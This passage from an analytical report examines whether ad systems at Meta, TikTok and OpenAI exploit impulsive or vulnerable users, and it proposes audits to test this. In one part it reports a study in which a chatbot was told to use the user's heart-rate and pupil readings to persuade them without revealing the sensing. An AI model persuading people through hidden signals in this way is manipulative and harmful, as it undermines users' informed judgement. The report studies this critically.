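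Facebook has admitted that the research existed and was used in dealings with an advertiser. The claim that anyone used it to time advertisements rests on a former insider's testimony, which deserves some weight, but not on records of when advertisements were shown. She left the company in 2017, so her account can't establish how the present system works. The dispute has also produced no public evidence on whether a girl who has just deleted a selfie is more likely to buy from a beauty advertisement or more likely to close the app.

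Facebook's 2017 denial is also narrower than it seems, because it concerned targeting tools and not ad delivery. A delivery system could pick out unhappy teenagers by a pattern of activity that unhappiness produces and that often precedes a beauty purchase, just as the simulated chatbots picked out susceptible users by their liking for red.

Meta could check from its own records whether a teenage girl sees more beauty advertisements in the hour after she deletes a selfie than in other hours when she is equally active. To test whether the timing affects sales, it could withhold those advertisements after a random half of the deletions. Withholding them would not harm the girls, so the experiment avoids the ethical problem of deliberately tempting them.

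### Choosing the moment

Companies already let software choose when to contact people. *Agentic Personalisation of Cross-Channel Marketing Experiences* (2025) describes a three-week randomised trial with 6.4 million users of a multi-service app. Both halves received standard marketing notifications. The treatment half also received notifications whose timing, wording and frequency an AI system chose for each person. The company has since extended the system to all its users.

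The trial can't isolate the effect of timing, because the treatment group also received different wording and additional messages. Even if timing alone had an effect, that wouldn't point to impulse, since a lunch offer will sell better at noon than at four. The fall in Taobao's conversion rates after midnight counts against the simplest version of the theory. To test the theory properly, a shop would need to send the same offer at random hours and delay payment for some customers, as in the earlier gadget example.

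Sensors may eventually reveal someone's state more directly than the time of day does. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people argue with a chatbot while wearing a virtual reality headset that measures heart rate and pupil size. In half the conversations, the researchers gave these measurements to the chatbot, GPT-4 Turbo, and told it to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the sensing chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 and the ordinary one's at 2.33. Over the whole study, people moved towards the chatbot's opinion in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

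The sensing chatbot had both the measurements and an instruction to adapt, while the ordinary chatbot had neither, so either could explain the difference in results. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the chatbot read people's feelings and used them. The sensing chatbot also asked fewer questions. About 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% of the ordinary chatbot's, and people may just have found a more assertive opponent more convincing. Giving the sensing chatbot another person's heart rate would have shown whether accurate readings mattered. The conversations were about everyday opinions, and changing one's mind about social media is a smaller commitment than buying something.

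After Wei and colleagues told participants about the sensing, its advantage in the ratings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. Disclosure might therefore offer some protection, but it always came halfway through the session, so the advantage may have shrunk because people were tiring of the argument. Opinions still moved towards the chatbot's position about as much as before. Research on political advertising gives another reason to doubt that disclosure protects people. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports that British participants rated political advertisements more persuasive when these matched their personality, and *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports that the advantage remained after an explicit warning.

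## Auditing who receives harmful ads

A highly persuasive advertisement does little harm if it seldom reaches the people it would hurt. An auditor judging the selection condition of the four-part test therefore needs to know who received which advertisement and why. Platforms rarely share their records of this, so outsiders rely on five other methods.

| Method | What it can show | How it can mislead | Does it separate targeting from delivery? |
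|---|---|---|---|
| Data donated by users | The advertisements that real people received | Volunteers are few and often unusual | Partly, where the advertiser set no targeting |
| Sock-puppet audit (simulated accounts) | How one change to an account alters what it receives | Simulated accounts don't behave like people | Not on its own, because the advertiser's settings stay hidden |
| Paid test campaign | Who receives an advertisement when the researcher sets the audience and budget | The advertisement is usually harmless | Yes |
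| Ad library | Which advertisements ran, and in how many versions | An advertisement with many versions may have reached few people | No |
| Leaked documents | What the company measured and decided | Outsiders see only a selection | Only if they describe the delivery system |

### Advertisements that users donate

Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023), in *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, followed 132 Americans for three months each between November 2021 and September 2022. A browser extension copied the ads in their Facebook feeds and Facebook's explanation of whom each advertiser had targeted. The researchers and two assistants sorted about 32,600 of the ads by hand. They visited the seller's page and read reviews to decide whether an offer was deceptive.

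The participants also rated advertisements they had seen. They disliked about half of those that were deceptive, were clickbait or seemed to break Facebook's rules, and 44% of those for sensitive products such as loans, weight-loss programmes, alcohol and online slot machines. They disliked 29% of those for ordinary products. Ali and colleagues call the more disliked groups of ads "problematic".

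Problematic advertisements made up 10% of the ads the median participant saw, but more than three times that share for some participants. Of the 132 participants, 36 received 80% of the deceptive impressions. Differences in how much people use Facebook account for some of this unevenness, since ordinary impressions were also unevenly spread, with 60 participants receiving 80% of them.

The share of problematic advertisements was 5.1 percentage points higher among participants born before 1980 than among younger ones. Advertisers caused some of this gap, because those behind deceptive and clickbait advertisements included older people in their audiences more often than other advertisers did. To isolate the effect of ad delivery, the researchers looked only at the advertisements that any American adult could have received, about a fifth of the total. The gap for these was 7.7 points, which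 the advertisers' choice of audience can't explain.

Facebook's delivery system therefore probably contributed to the gap, but it may not have picked older people because they were easy to fool. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) lists three main causes of skewed delivery: predicted relevance, differences in how often groups respond, and competition from other advertisers. It cites a study in which ads for science and engineering jobs reached more men because women cost more to reach. Scams might similarly reach older people because fewer honest advertisers compete to reach them. In that case, the system wouldn't be selecting victims for a weakness, though they would lose just as much money.

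The panel was also small. Ali and colleagues found that untargeted deceptive advertisements went disproportionately to Hispanic participants, of whom there were only 16. The study covered only desktop computers. Meta has since rebuilt much of its advertising system, so the results are weaker evidence about Facebook now than about Facebook in 2022.

### Inferring a person's traits from their advertisements

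In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) used a larger donated collection of about 435,000 ad impressions from 891 Australian Facebook users between 2021 and 2023. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google AI model, describe each ad and then guess six facts about the person who had seen the ads. The table compares the model's accuracy with that of random guesses weighted by national statistics.

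| Trait | AI model | Weighted random guess |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 75% | 50% |
| Age (seven brackets) | 41% | 15% |
| Education | 45% | 27% |
| Employment | 62% | 47% |
| Party preference | 40% | 20% |
| Income (twelve brackets) | 9% | 8% |

The advertisements clearly carried information about gender and age. The other results are less impressive than they look. Always guessing that a volunteer worked full-time would have been right 57% of the time. The volunteers were also very unlike the rest of the country, which makes national statistics a weak baseline. Always guessing the most common party preference nationally would have been right for only 3% of them.

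Chen and colleagues note that in 2022 Meta stopped letting advertisers target people by sensitive categories such as political belief. They argue that ad delivery still reveals these traits, but their data begin before the change and don't separate delivery from targeting. For example, if a shop targets women, its ads will reveal a user's gender however the platform delivers them.

The study didn't try to infer impulsiveness, but an auditor could adapt its method to compare volunteers who have joined a gambling self-exclusion scheme with others who bet equally often but haven't joined. If a model could predict which group a volunteer belonged to using only the ads they received, the two groups must be receiving different ads. The auditor could then check whether the people trying to stop were seeing more or fewer offers to bet.

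A fraudster could use the same technique. Chen and colleagues warn that an ordinary-looking browser extension, such as a coupon finder, could quietly collect the ads a person sees and use them to profile that person outside the platform's control.

### Simulated users on TikTok

Real users differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell why their ads differ. Sabri, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *From Scroll to Sale*, avoided this problem by running 56 automated TikTok accounts in March and April 2026. The accounts viewed about 80,000 videos, 30% of which were ads.

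The first experiment varied only how accounts interacted with videos. Some just scrolled, while the others liked, shared or commented on about one video in ten. Ads made up 25.7% of the feed for accounts that scrolled, 30.8% for those that liked videos and 35.2% for those that shared them. Commenting made almost no difference (25.9%), but the comments were random emojis, and the researchers suspect that TikTok treated this as unusual behaviour. TikTok also blocked them from following other users, which shows that a platform's defences against bots can disrupt an audit.

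The second experiment used phone price as a stand-in for income. Ads made up 33.9% of the feed on an $80 phone, 31.5% on a $499 phone and 29.1% on a $924 phone. Each phone had only eight accounts, and the link between price and the number of ads was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The median discount in ads that mentioned one was 45% on the cheapest phone and 20% on the most expensive. TikTok lets advertisers target people by the price of their device, so the audit can't show whether advertisers or TikTok's delivery system caused the difference.

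The audit did not measure how many advertisements were harmful. The first experiment suggests that impulsive people would see more advertising if they like and share more videos, but automated accounts can't show whether they do. These accounts also have no considered preferences, so an audit that uses them can address selection but not divergence or loss.

AI can make simulated accounts more realistic. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents control of 1,120 accounts on X after the 2024 American election. Each agent had a persona and chose which posts to like or which authors to follow. Copies of the same persona differed only in the age, gender or location that X could see. Changing these details had little average effect on the unpaid posts the accounts received, but it had effects in different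 directions for particular personas.

An advertising audit could give some agents the persona of a gambler who is trying to stop. It should report results for that persona separately, because an average across all accounts could hide a higher rate of harmful ads shown to those agents.

### Test campaigns and ad libraries

Researchers can be sure of the targeting only if they buy the ads themselves. They can then give two ads the same audience and budget and compare who receives each one. This measures divergent delivery, which spoils comparisons of wording. Corpus and Koenecke cite tests in which Facebook delivered bodybuilding ads to an audience that was more than 80% male, and ads for "predatory colleges" were more likely to reach Black users than white users. The college result is more relevant to exploitation because the product itself may harm the buyer.

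Researchers mostly test harmless ads, because it is difficult to justify paying to show people a real scam or to offer bets to someone trying to stop gambling. They also depend on the categories the platform reports. Corpus and Koenecke worked with a state agency whose Google ads for small-business support went disproportionately to men. Google had no gender label for some users, and a label for something like poor self-control would be much harder to obtain.

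Ad libraries, which are searchable public archives of a platform's advertisements, are useful for proving that an advertisement ran. In its lawsuit against Meta, Rhode Island cites an advertisement that promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and appeared in more than 2,000 versions in Meta's library (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). But the number of versions doesn't show whether the advertisement mostly reached worried people in their seventies or people of all ages.

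### Gambling, alcohol, weight loss and children

Ali and colleagues grouped gambling, alcohol and weight-loss advertisements with other sensitive, non-financial products. They found no significant differences by age, gender, race or education in how much of this advertising people saw. But the advertisers chose narrower audiences, with a median of about 50 million people, compared with 118 million for ordinary products.

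Up to a quarter of these advertisements used lookalike audiences, which software builds by finding people who resemble an advertiser's existing customers. If a betting site's best customers include people with gambling problems, the software could find more people like them.

In a preliminary check of the Australian data, Chen and colleagues found that socioeconomically vulnerable groups saw more gambling advertisements, and that exposure to alcohol advertisements varied by age and gender. The gambling result justifies further investigation, but it doesn't show whether the people who saw more of these advertisements wanted to stop gambling. Poorer people might also have visited more betting sites, in which case the advertising system could have been responding to their interest in betting.

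Ali and colleagues cite research on people with a history of dieting, eating disorders or body stigma who suffered emotional and physical harm from weight-loss advertisements. This is evidence of harm, but it doesn't show that a platform picked these people out.

The TikTok audit used accounts aged 26 and 46, so it provides no direct evidence about children. Sabri and colleagues cite an earlier audit that compared accounts aged 13 and 18 and found that age affected the advertisements they received. To establish exploitation, an audit would also have to show that children received more of the advertisements that harmed them, and that the system chose those children because they were likely to give in.

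### What Meta's own documents revealed

In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta's staff had tried to measure harmful advertising on its platforms (Horwitz, 2025). Late in 2024, they projected that about 10% of the year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. They also estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, those with clear signs of fraud. These alone earned Meta about $7 billion a year.

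Meta's software estimates how likely an advertiser is to be committing fraud, but the company banned advertisers only when the estimate was at least 95%. This threshold protects honest businesses from mistaken bans, but it also lets many fraudsters continue. If the software correctly gives each of 1,000 advertisers an 80% chance of being fraudulent, about 800 of them are fraudsters, and all 1,000 can keep advertising.

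Meta charged higher auction prices to likely fraudsters who fell below the threshold for a ban, and called these charges "penalty bids". Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

According to the documents, in the first half of 2025 Meta didn't allow the team that vetted suspicious advertisers to take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Some large advertisers could collect more than 500 strikes for breaking the rules before Meta shut them down.

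Stone called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta had later found the true figure to be lower, but declined to provide it. He also said the documents gave a selective view, that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025.

An internal estimate could well be too high, but without Meta's revised figure nobody outside the company can tell by how much. The fall in user reports is encouraging, though people may stop reporting scams if they think it is pointless. In 2023, Meta's staff estimated that the company had ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages.

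A second Reuters investigation, published by Horwitz and Engen Tham in December 2025, suggests that enforcement can make a large difference. Meta's staff calculated that 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. A dedicated team cut this to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the figure had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams worldwide.

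### How clicking on one scam can lead to more

These totals don't show who received the scam advertisements. But according to the same documents, people who click on them are likely to see more, because Meta's system tries to match advertisements to people's interests.

The auction described earlier could produce this result without anyone intending it. Suppose a fake investment scheme bids $20 and its best honest rival has a score of $0.15. Quality is equal, so it can be left out. For someone who has never clicked on such a scheme, the estimated action rate is 1.0%, and for someone who has clicked on several it is 2.5%:

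New user: $20 × 0.010 = $0.20

Frequent clicker: $20 × 0.025 = $0.50

The scam wins both slots. If a penalty halves its score, it gets $0.10 for the new user and loses that slot, but gets $0.25 for the frequent clicker and still wins. Meta's actual penalty may work differently, but if it works like this, it reduces the total number of scam ads while concentrating the rest on the people most likely to respond.

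This loop is the clearest documented case of a personalisation system acting on susceptibility. Meta's own documents show that when a real person responds to a scam, the system shows that person more scams. Ali and colleagues could only compare broad groups, such as older and younger people, and the susceptible users in the chatbot experiment were simulated. Users' considered preference is also easy to establish in this case, because nobody wants to be defrauded.

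The loop does not show that the system exploits impulse, because scams work mainly by deceiving people, as the glossy products in the earlier model do. Horwitz describes a former Canadian army officer who lost C$40,000 in a cryptocurrency scam after hackers took over a friend's Facebook account. The officer said his guard was down because he thought he was talking to someone he trusted. That scam didn't use a paid advertisement, but fake celebrity endorsements abuse trust in much the same way.

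The delayed-payment test would need an extra group to separate impulse from deception. People in this group would face the same delay but also be told that the seller is a suspected fraudster. If people paid after the delay alone but not when they were also warned, deception would be the better explanation. Many scams also create false urgency, so some victims may be both deceived and rushed.

People who click on a scam advertisement also don't necessarily lose money. Horwitz's report doesn't include figures for how many more scams people see after clicking on one, or how much more money they lose. Some people may click because they are interested in investing, and so see more investment advertisements, both honest and dishonest.

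Meta could measure the loop by choosing people who clicked on an ad it later removed for fraud, and deleting that click from the histories of a random half of them. If the people whose click was kept then saw more scams than the others, the click would be the cause. The test would expose nobody to additional fraud, and if deleting the clicks reduced the number of scams people saw, Meta could do it for everyone.

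### From the documents to the courts

Plaintiffs in several American lawsuits now allege that Meta directs scams to susceptible people. The Consumer Federation of America sued in April 2026. It alleges that Meta continues to show scam advertisements from high-risk advertisers to the users most likely to engage with them, according to Tech Justice Law's *Consumer Federation of America v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. In May, Santa Clara County in California alleged that Meta's algorithms can show more fraudulent advertisements to people who have clicked on one, the Miami Herald reported.

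*Meta sued over crypto fraud* (Kitson, 2026) reports another lawsuit, filed against Meta in September by three people who say they lost money to scams. They allege that fraudsters can use Meta's generative AI to make hundreds of versions of an advertisement, optimised to reach vulnerable users.

Rhode Island sued Meta over scam advertisements on 22 October 2026, becoming the first state to do so, although the US Virgin Islands, a territory, had already brought a similar case. The state alleges that Meta knowingly and intentionally used data about its users to help advertisers target the vulnerable people most likely to engage with scams (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). It wants financial penalties, repayment to consumers and a court-appointed monitor. Meta called the lawsuit "unfounded" and said it had removed more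 than 159 million scam advertisements in the past year (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*).

Rhode Island's allegation goes further than the November 2025 Reuters article. The Attorney General's Office cites Reuters for the claim that Meta knows which consumers are most vulnerable to scams and uses this knowledge to help advertisers reach them. The article reported that the personalisation system shows more scams to people who click on them, which could happen without anyone at Meta intending it. This difference affects how much Meta is to blame, but doesn't change the result of the four-part test.

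The number of lawsuits also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Rhode Island's complaint cites the Reuters reporting, and Meta says Santa Clara's relies on it too, according to Fortune (2026). An auditor should treat the cases as resting largely on the same documents unless the plaintiffs produce new ones.

In an earlier case about investment scams, Meta invoked Section 230, an American law that generally protects internet companies from liability for what others publish on their services. The judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground because, if the allegations were true, Meta had played too large a part in creating the ads to be protected. He later dismissed it because federal securities law barred the claims. Neither ruling decided whether the allegations were true.

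If one of the current cases reaches the stage where the parties must share evidence, the plaintiffs could ask for Meta's delivery records for ads it later removed for fraud, and for the earlier clicks of the people who received them. They could then compare people who had clicked on a scam with people who had similar interests but had clicked only on honest investment ads. If the first group then received many more scam ads, an interest in investing would not explain the difference.

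## Examining how chatbot ads are chosen and limited

Most advertising systems infer what people want from what they view, click and buy. People often tell a chatbot what they want, along with their budget, reasons and doubts. In 2026 OpenAI began selling ads beside conversations with its chatbot, ChatGPT, and using what people write to choose the ads.

### From a test to a self-service market

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once called advertising a "last resort" and its combination with AI "uniquely unsettling", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*. But on 16 January 2026 the company announced a test of ads in ChatGPT, according to Goldman's (2026) *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*. The test began in the United States on 9 February, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. Adults on the Free plan and the paid Go plan may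 see ads, while Plus, Pro and business accounts have none.

At first, ChatGPT advertisers paid for impressions. On 5 May, OpenAI introduced payment by click and Ads Manager, a self-service tool for buying ads (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). It had recently added conversion tracking, so a shop could report a purchase or sign-up to OpenAI. By 31 August, most campaigns used click bidding or bidding optimised for an outcome, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

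Charging by click gave OpenAI a direct financial interest in whether people click on ads. The Next Web reported that in late March a leaked sales document from StackAdapt, an advertising technology company, offered ChatGPT ads for as little as $15 per thousand impressions, a quarter of the launch price. OpenAI earned that money whether or not anyone clicked. It now recommends that advertisers who pay by click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5. At those prices, an ad has to attract three to five clicks per thousand impressions to earn OpenAI the same $15.

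ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. Ads had reached the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by 11 August, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). On 31 August, OpenAI opened self-service ad buying across Europe, India, the Middle East and North Africa. It also reported advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, about as much as Meta takes in every day and a half.

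### How the system picks an ad

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT which shoes to buy for a first marathon on a budget of $80. A shop that wants to reach such buyers has already uploaded an ad, set a maximum bid and written a "context hint", which describes the conversations where its product may be relevant. The hint might read "people training for their first long race". Hints can be up to 280 characters long, according to the online guide *LLM Ads Explained* (2026). OpenAI's guide for advertisers, also titled *Ads in ChatGPT*, explains that hints help match ads to conversations but don't guarantee that an ad will appear in any particular one.

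EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the ads are then chosen. Software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are strings of numbers that represent its meaning, and uses them to find matching ads. A language model also interprets the chat and suggests ads. The system assesses each ad's eligibility, relevance and likely engagement, and removes duplicates and ads that break a policy or have run out of budget. An auction then determines the placement and price. The system can still drop an ad that seems inappropriate or arrives too late. The winning ad appears below ChatGPT's reply, with a neutral introduction written by a separate model.

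ChatGPT's ad system always uses the current conversation, the ad, the page it links to and the advertiser's targeting choices to decide which ads to show. If the user has personalisation turned on, it may also use past chats, saved memories about the user and the ads the user has clicked or hidden. Users who turn personalisation off still see ads, but the system chooses them without this information. OpenAI's initial rollout of personalised ads excludes Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

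OpenAI calls the auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price", but gives no formula. In a common version of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. Suppose shop A bids $5 per click and has a relevance score of 0.4, while shop B bids $4 and scores 0.8:

A: $5 × 0.4 = 2.00

B: $4 × 0.8 = 3.20

B wins and pays 2.00 ÷ 0.8 = $2.50 for a click. This resembles Meta's auction. If the relevance score includes the predicted chance of a click or a sale, the auction will favour ads that play on impulse wherever impulse makes people more likely to respond, but it has no particular tendency to do so if the score measures only how well the ad fits the topic.

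OpenAI's description suggests that predicted response affects which ads are chosen. The system selects ads for "expected relevance and outcomes", and the advertiser decides which outcome matters by choosing views, clicks or conversions. An advertiser can choose conversions and still pay by click, so that the system selects for likely buyers but OpenAI charges for the visit. OpenAI's examples of what shops can report are purchases, leads and sign-ups, none of which shows whether buyers were glad of what they bought.

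OpenAI also promises not to optimise for time spent, which removes one reason to keep people chatting but doesn't limit how strongly the system can push them to buy something. It also promises to put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue, but this is difficult to check because OpenAI hasn't published how much weight user value has in the auction.

### What a click means in a conversation

OpenAI argues that many ChatGPT conversations are about a decision, so a click can be a meaningful sign that an ad helped. That is plausible for the marathon runner, who has stated a wish, as a search engine user does, and has also given a budget. An ad that fits both may serve the runner's considered preference better than any ad based on what Instagram could infer from a few running videos.

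The argument is weaker for some newer placements. In October OpenAI introduced a visual format, described in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), that shows several pictures from one advertiser while ChatGPT generates an image. The ad disappears when the image is ready. Someone waiting for a birthday card isn't comparing products, and a click then is closer to a tap in a feed. OpenAI has also signed deals with the advertising technology companies Magnite and PubMatic to find more advertisers for empty slots, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*.

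Chatbot users sometimes write down their considered preferences, for instance that they have promised themselves not to buy any more shoes this year. ChatGPT's ads system can read such a preference before choosing an ad, whereas an auditor studying Instagram would have to reconstruct it from surveys, blocks or delayed payments.

An auditor could use this to run a simple test. Pairs of simulated accounts would ask the same question about running shoes, and one account in each pair would add that the user was trying to stop buying shoes they didn't need. If the second account saw fewer shoe ads, the system would be acting in line with the user's aim, whether or not by design. Equal numbers would mean that the statement made no difference. If the second account saw more, that would be evidence of selection under the four-part test, though the auditor should first check that the extra mention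 of shoes hadn't simply made the ads look more relevant.

### What OpenAI keeps apart

OpenAI's central promise is that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. According to EconoTimes, the ads run on separate models and code, so a failure in the ads system doesn't delay a reply. ChatGPT has no access to the ad beneath its answer unless the user shares it, and OpenAI says advertisers cannot shape or rank the answers. If this is accurate, it rules out sponsored steering, in which a chatbot favours a paid product in its answers.

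When personalisation is on, the ads system can draw on ChatGPT's replies as well as the user's messages. If ChatGPT recommends cushioned shoes to a runner, an ad for cushioned shoes may appear directly below. The runner may find the ad useful, but the advertiser benefits from the trust people place in ChatGPT's answers, even though it has no power to change them.

Using separate software for ads also doesn't determine how the company will train its chatbot in future. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model that its developer had trained to generate advertising revenue. This worry about incentives is reasonable, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has trained ChatGPT that way.

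The boundary is less clear once someone clicks an ad. In September OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, introduced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A person who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent that the business sponsors. The runner might ask ChatGPT about shoes, receive an independent answer, click the ad and then ask a shoe company's agent the same question. OpenAI's promise covers ChatGPT's own answers, and the shoe company has an obvious reason to want the agent it pays for to recommend its shoes. OpenAI could test whether people keep this in mind after switching chats by asking them who they think they are talking to.

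OpenAI can now also modify an ad's headlines, resize its images and translate its text to make it more relevant, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026). Like Meta's AdLlama, this lets software adjust an advertiser's wording. If OpenAI judges the new headlines by clicks, the same question arises of whether they inform people better or tempt them more.

OpenAI promises privacy too. Advertisers don't receive people's chats, names or email addresses, and see only totals such as views and clicks. But StackAdapt now lets advertisers show more ads, on streaming television and websites, to people who saw an ad in ChatGPT. Rijo (2026), in *StackAdapt lets advertisers retarget ChatGPT ad viewers on CTV and display*, points out that nobody has explained how the matching works. This matters because the system picks ads to suit conversations. If an ad appears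 only in chats about marathon training, a list of the people who saw it would show who had probably discussed marathon training, even if advertisers never saw the chats.

### Conversations that carry no ads

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, set out two kinds of conversation in which ads should not appear. One kind is "brand-unsafe", meaning that advertisers wouldn't want their names beside it, such as hate speech or political campaigning. The other is a "sensitive user context", in which an ad could intrude on someone in difficulty. The second kind includes:

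- unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, such as letting it displace human support
- a sensitive health condition affecting the user, a relative or a close friend, or serious mental distress
- grief, loneliness, relationship distress, coercion or unstable housing
- urgent legal trouble or serious financial hardship

OpenAI's brand-unsafe list includes gambling, so it keeps ads out of all discussions about betting, not only those in which someone admits to a problem. It separately bans ads for betting, lotteries and casino games, so someone trying to stop gambling should not receive a free-bet offer in ChatGPT, whatever they are talking about. An ad for a hotel stay at a casino resort may still be allowed if gambling isn't its focus.

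In April, OpenAI stopped automatically blocking ads in conversations that involve medical, legal or financial advice. An ad may appear beside a general question about how much sleep adults need, but should not appear beside a message about the user's own serious illness. A passing mention of a sensitive subject doesn't necessarily rule out ads. Anyone counting ads beside healthcare prompts to find violations therefore has to separate out the prompts that disclose a personal condition, because only ads beside those would suggest that the safeguards had failed.

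OpenAI also bans ads for diet pills, debt settlement and health products that exploit body image or distress. In the United States, it may approve advertisers of credit cards and personal loans case by case. Present bias can make both products look better than they are. The policy forbids misleading claims about prices and outcomes, but it has no specific rule about truthful pressure, such as a real discount that ends tonight.

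### Recognising vulnerability

Software has to recognise grief before it can withhold an ad from a grieving person, so OpenAI's exclusions imply that its systems can identify loneliness, money trouble and emotional dependence from what people write, at least some of the time. In 2017 Facebook defended itself by denying that it offered tools for targeting people by emotional state. OpenAI uses this ability to withhold ads, and there is no evidence that it uses it to target them. But the same ability could be used for targeting, so the protection depends on OpenAI keeping to its policy.

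Nobody outside the company knows how accurately the software recognises the listed vulnerabilities. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights doubts that a language model can reliably identify the sensitive ones among billions of personal questions. Suppose 20,000 of every million conversations involve one of these vulnerabilities. Even if the software caught 90% of them, ads could still appear in the other 2,000. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, so the total could be very large.

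The filter would be more likely to miss people whose difficulties are less obvious. Someone who describes an eviction notice will be easier for software to recognise than someone who asks, three times in a week, for the cheapest way to feed two children. If people like the second are also more likely to click on loan ads, a system that optimises for clicks will tend to show them more of those ads.

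OpenAI could measure this by having trained reviewers look for the listed vulnerabilities in a random sample of conversations that carried ads, with names and other identifying details removed. It could publish the share that the filter missed, which would show how well the safeguard works. It could also publish whether people in the missed conversations clicked or bought more often than others, which would show whether the safeguard's failures are profitable.

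Another gap is that the policy governs where an ad may appear but doesn't specify which past conversations can help choose it. Someone might write about a bereavement on Monday, see no ads, and ask for a soup recipe on Tuesday. The recipe conversation can carry an ad, and if personalisation is on, memories and past chats can inform which ad is chosen. OpenAI promises not to give advertisers sensitive information, but its own ads system could still use it. An auditor could check by having some simulated accounts mention a bereavement on the first day and others not, then comparing the ads the two groups receive on the second.

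These exclusions also protect people in distress rather than people who are tempted. Nothing in the policy would keep a shoe ad out of a conversation with the midnight shoe buyer, who is not grieving, lonely or poor. The exclusions are worth having because distress can make people more susceptible, but much impulse buying happens when people are not in distress.

### Choosing to go without ads

Users on the Free plan can turn ads off entirely if they accept fewer messages and lose some features, such as image generation. They make this choice in advance, much as people set limits in the 2020 screen-time experiment. But when ad-free users run out of messages, ChatGPT may show a banner offering an upgrade or a button to turn ads back on.

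The button appears when the drawback of having no ads is most immediate. A student halfway through an essay may press it without thinking about why they turned ads off, or because they have learned that the limit is too low and sensibly changed their mind. OpenAI could distinguish the two by making the change last only until the next day for a random half of users, then asking whether they want to keep it. If most of them went back to having no ads, the banner's effect would depend on a temporary impulse.

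### Checking whether poorer users see more ads

An auditor could check whether ChatGPT shows more ads to poorer users by giving simulated accounts different income profiles and counting the ads each receives. One reason to check is that Sabri and colleagues found more ads on cheaper phones when they audited TikTok, although that difference could have been due to chance.

If the lower-income accounts did receive more ads, advertisers might have targeted budget-conscious shoppers, the accounts' users might have asked about subjects that attract more advertisers, or the system might have predicted a higher response from them. Only the last explanation would point towards selection by the delivery system, and even then the higher response might reflect interest in a bargain rather than weakness. Receiving more ads also wouldn't mean that the ads were more harmful.

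Researchers could use Ads Manager to separate these explanations. They could buy a harmless ad with a fixed bid, budget and context hint, then have simulated accounts with different income profiles ask the same questions. If the lower-income accounts still saw the ad more often, neither the advertiser's targeting nor the subject of the conversation could explain the gap. Competition from other advertisers could still explain it, so the researchers would have to repeat the test at several bids. They could also turn personalisation off for a random half of the accounts. If the gap disappeared for that half, the system must have been using what it remembered about the accounts.

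Among real users, OpenAI's pricing probably makes people with lower incomes more likely to see ads, even before any auction takes place. People who can afford Plus or Pro see no ads, while those who can't must accept ads or a more limited service. Any harm from ChatGPT's ads will therefore fall mostly on people who pay little or nothing, although this pricing doesn't itself exploit an impulse.

### Other companies' chatbots

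Google and Microsoft have extended their existing advertising businesses to their AI products. According to *LLM Ads Explained*, ads in Microsoft's Copilot and in Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews, which answer searches with generated text, come from campaigns that advertisers already run. Goldman reported, however, that two days before OpenAI's announcement in January, Google insisted it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, which doesn't rule out adding them later.

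Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has committed to keeping it free of ads. Perplexity, an AI search company, tried advertising and then abandoned it. A chatbot without ads has no auction that could favour ads that exploit impulses, but its maker may still want people to use it more or buy a subscription.

Meta uses people's conversations with its AI assistant to help select the ads they see on its other services, so the ads appear away from the conversations that influenced them. A ChatGPT user sees an ad directly below the exchange that prompted it and can guess at the connection. Someone who tells Meta's assistant about a bad week and sees an ad for shoes on Instagram two days later is much less likely to notice a connection, and an auditor who examined only the chat would find no ads. To detect the effect, the auditor would have to compare the Instagram ads shown over the following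 days to pairs of accounts with otherwise the same history, where only one account in each pair had mentioned the bad week.

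## Testing whether a chatbot steers purchases unnoticed

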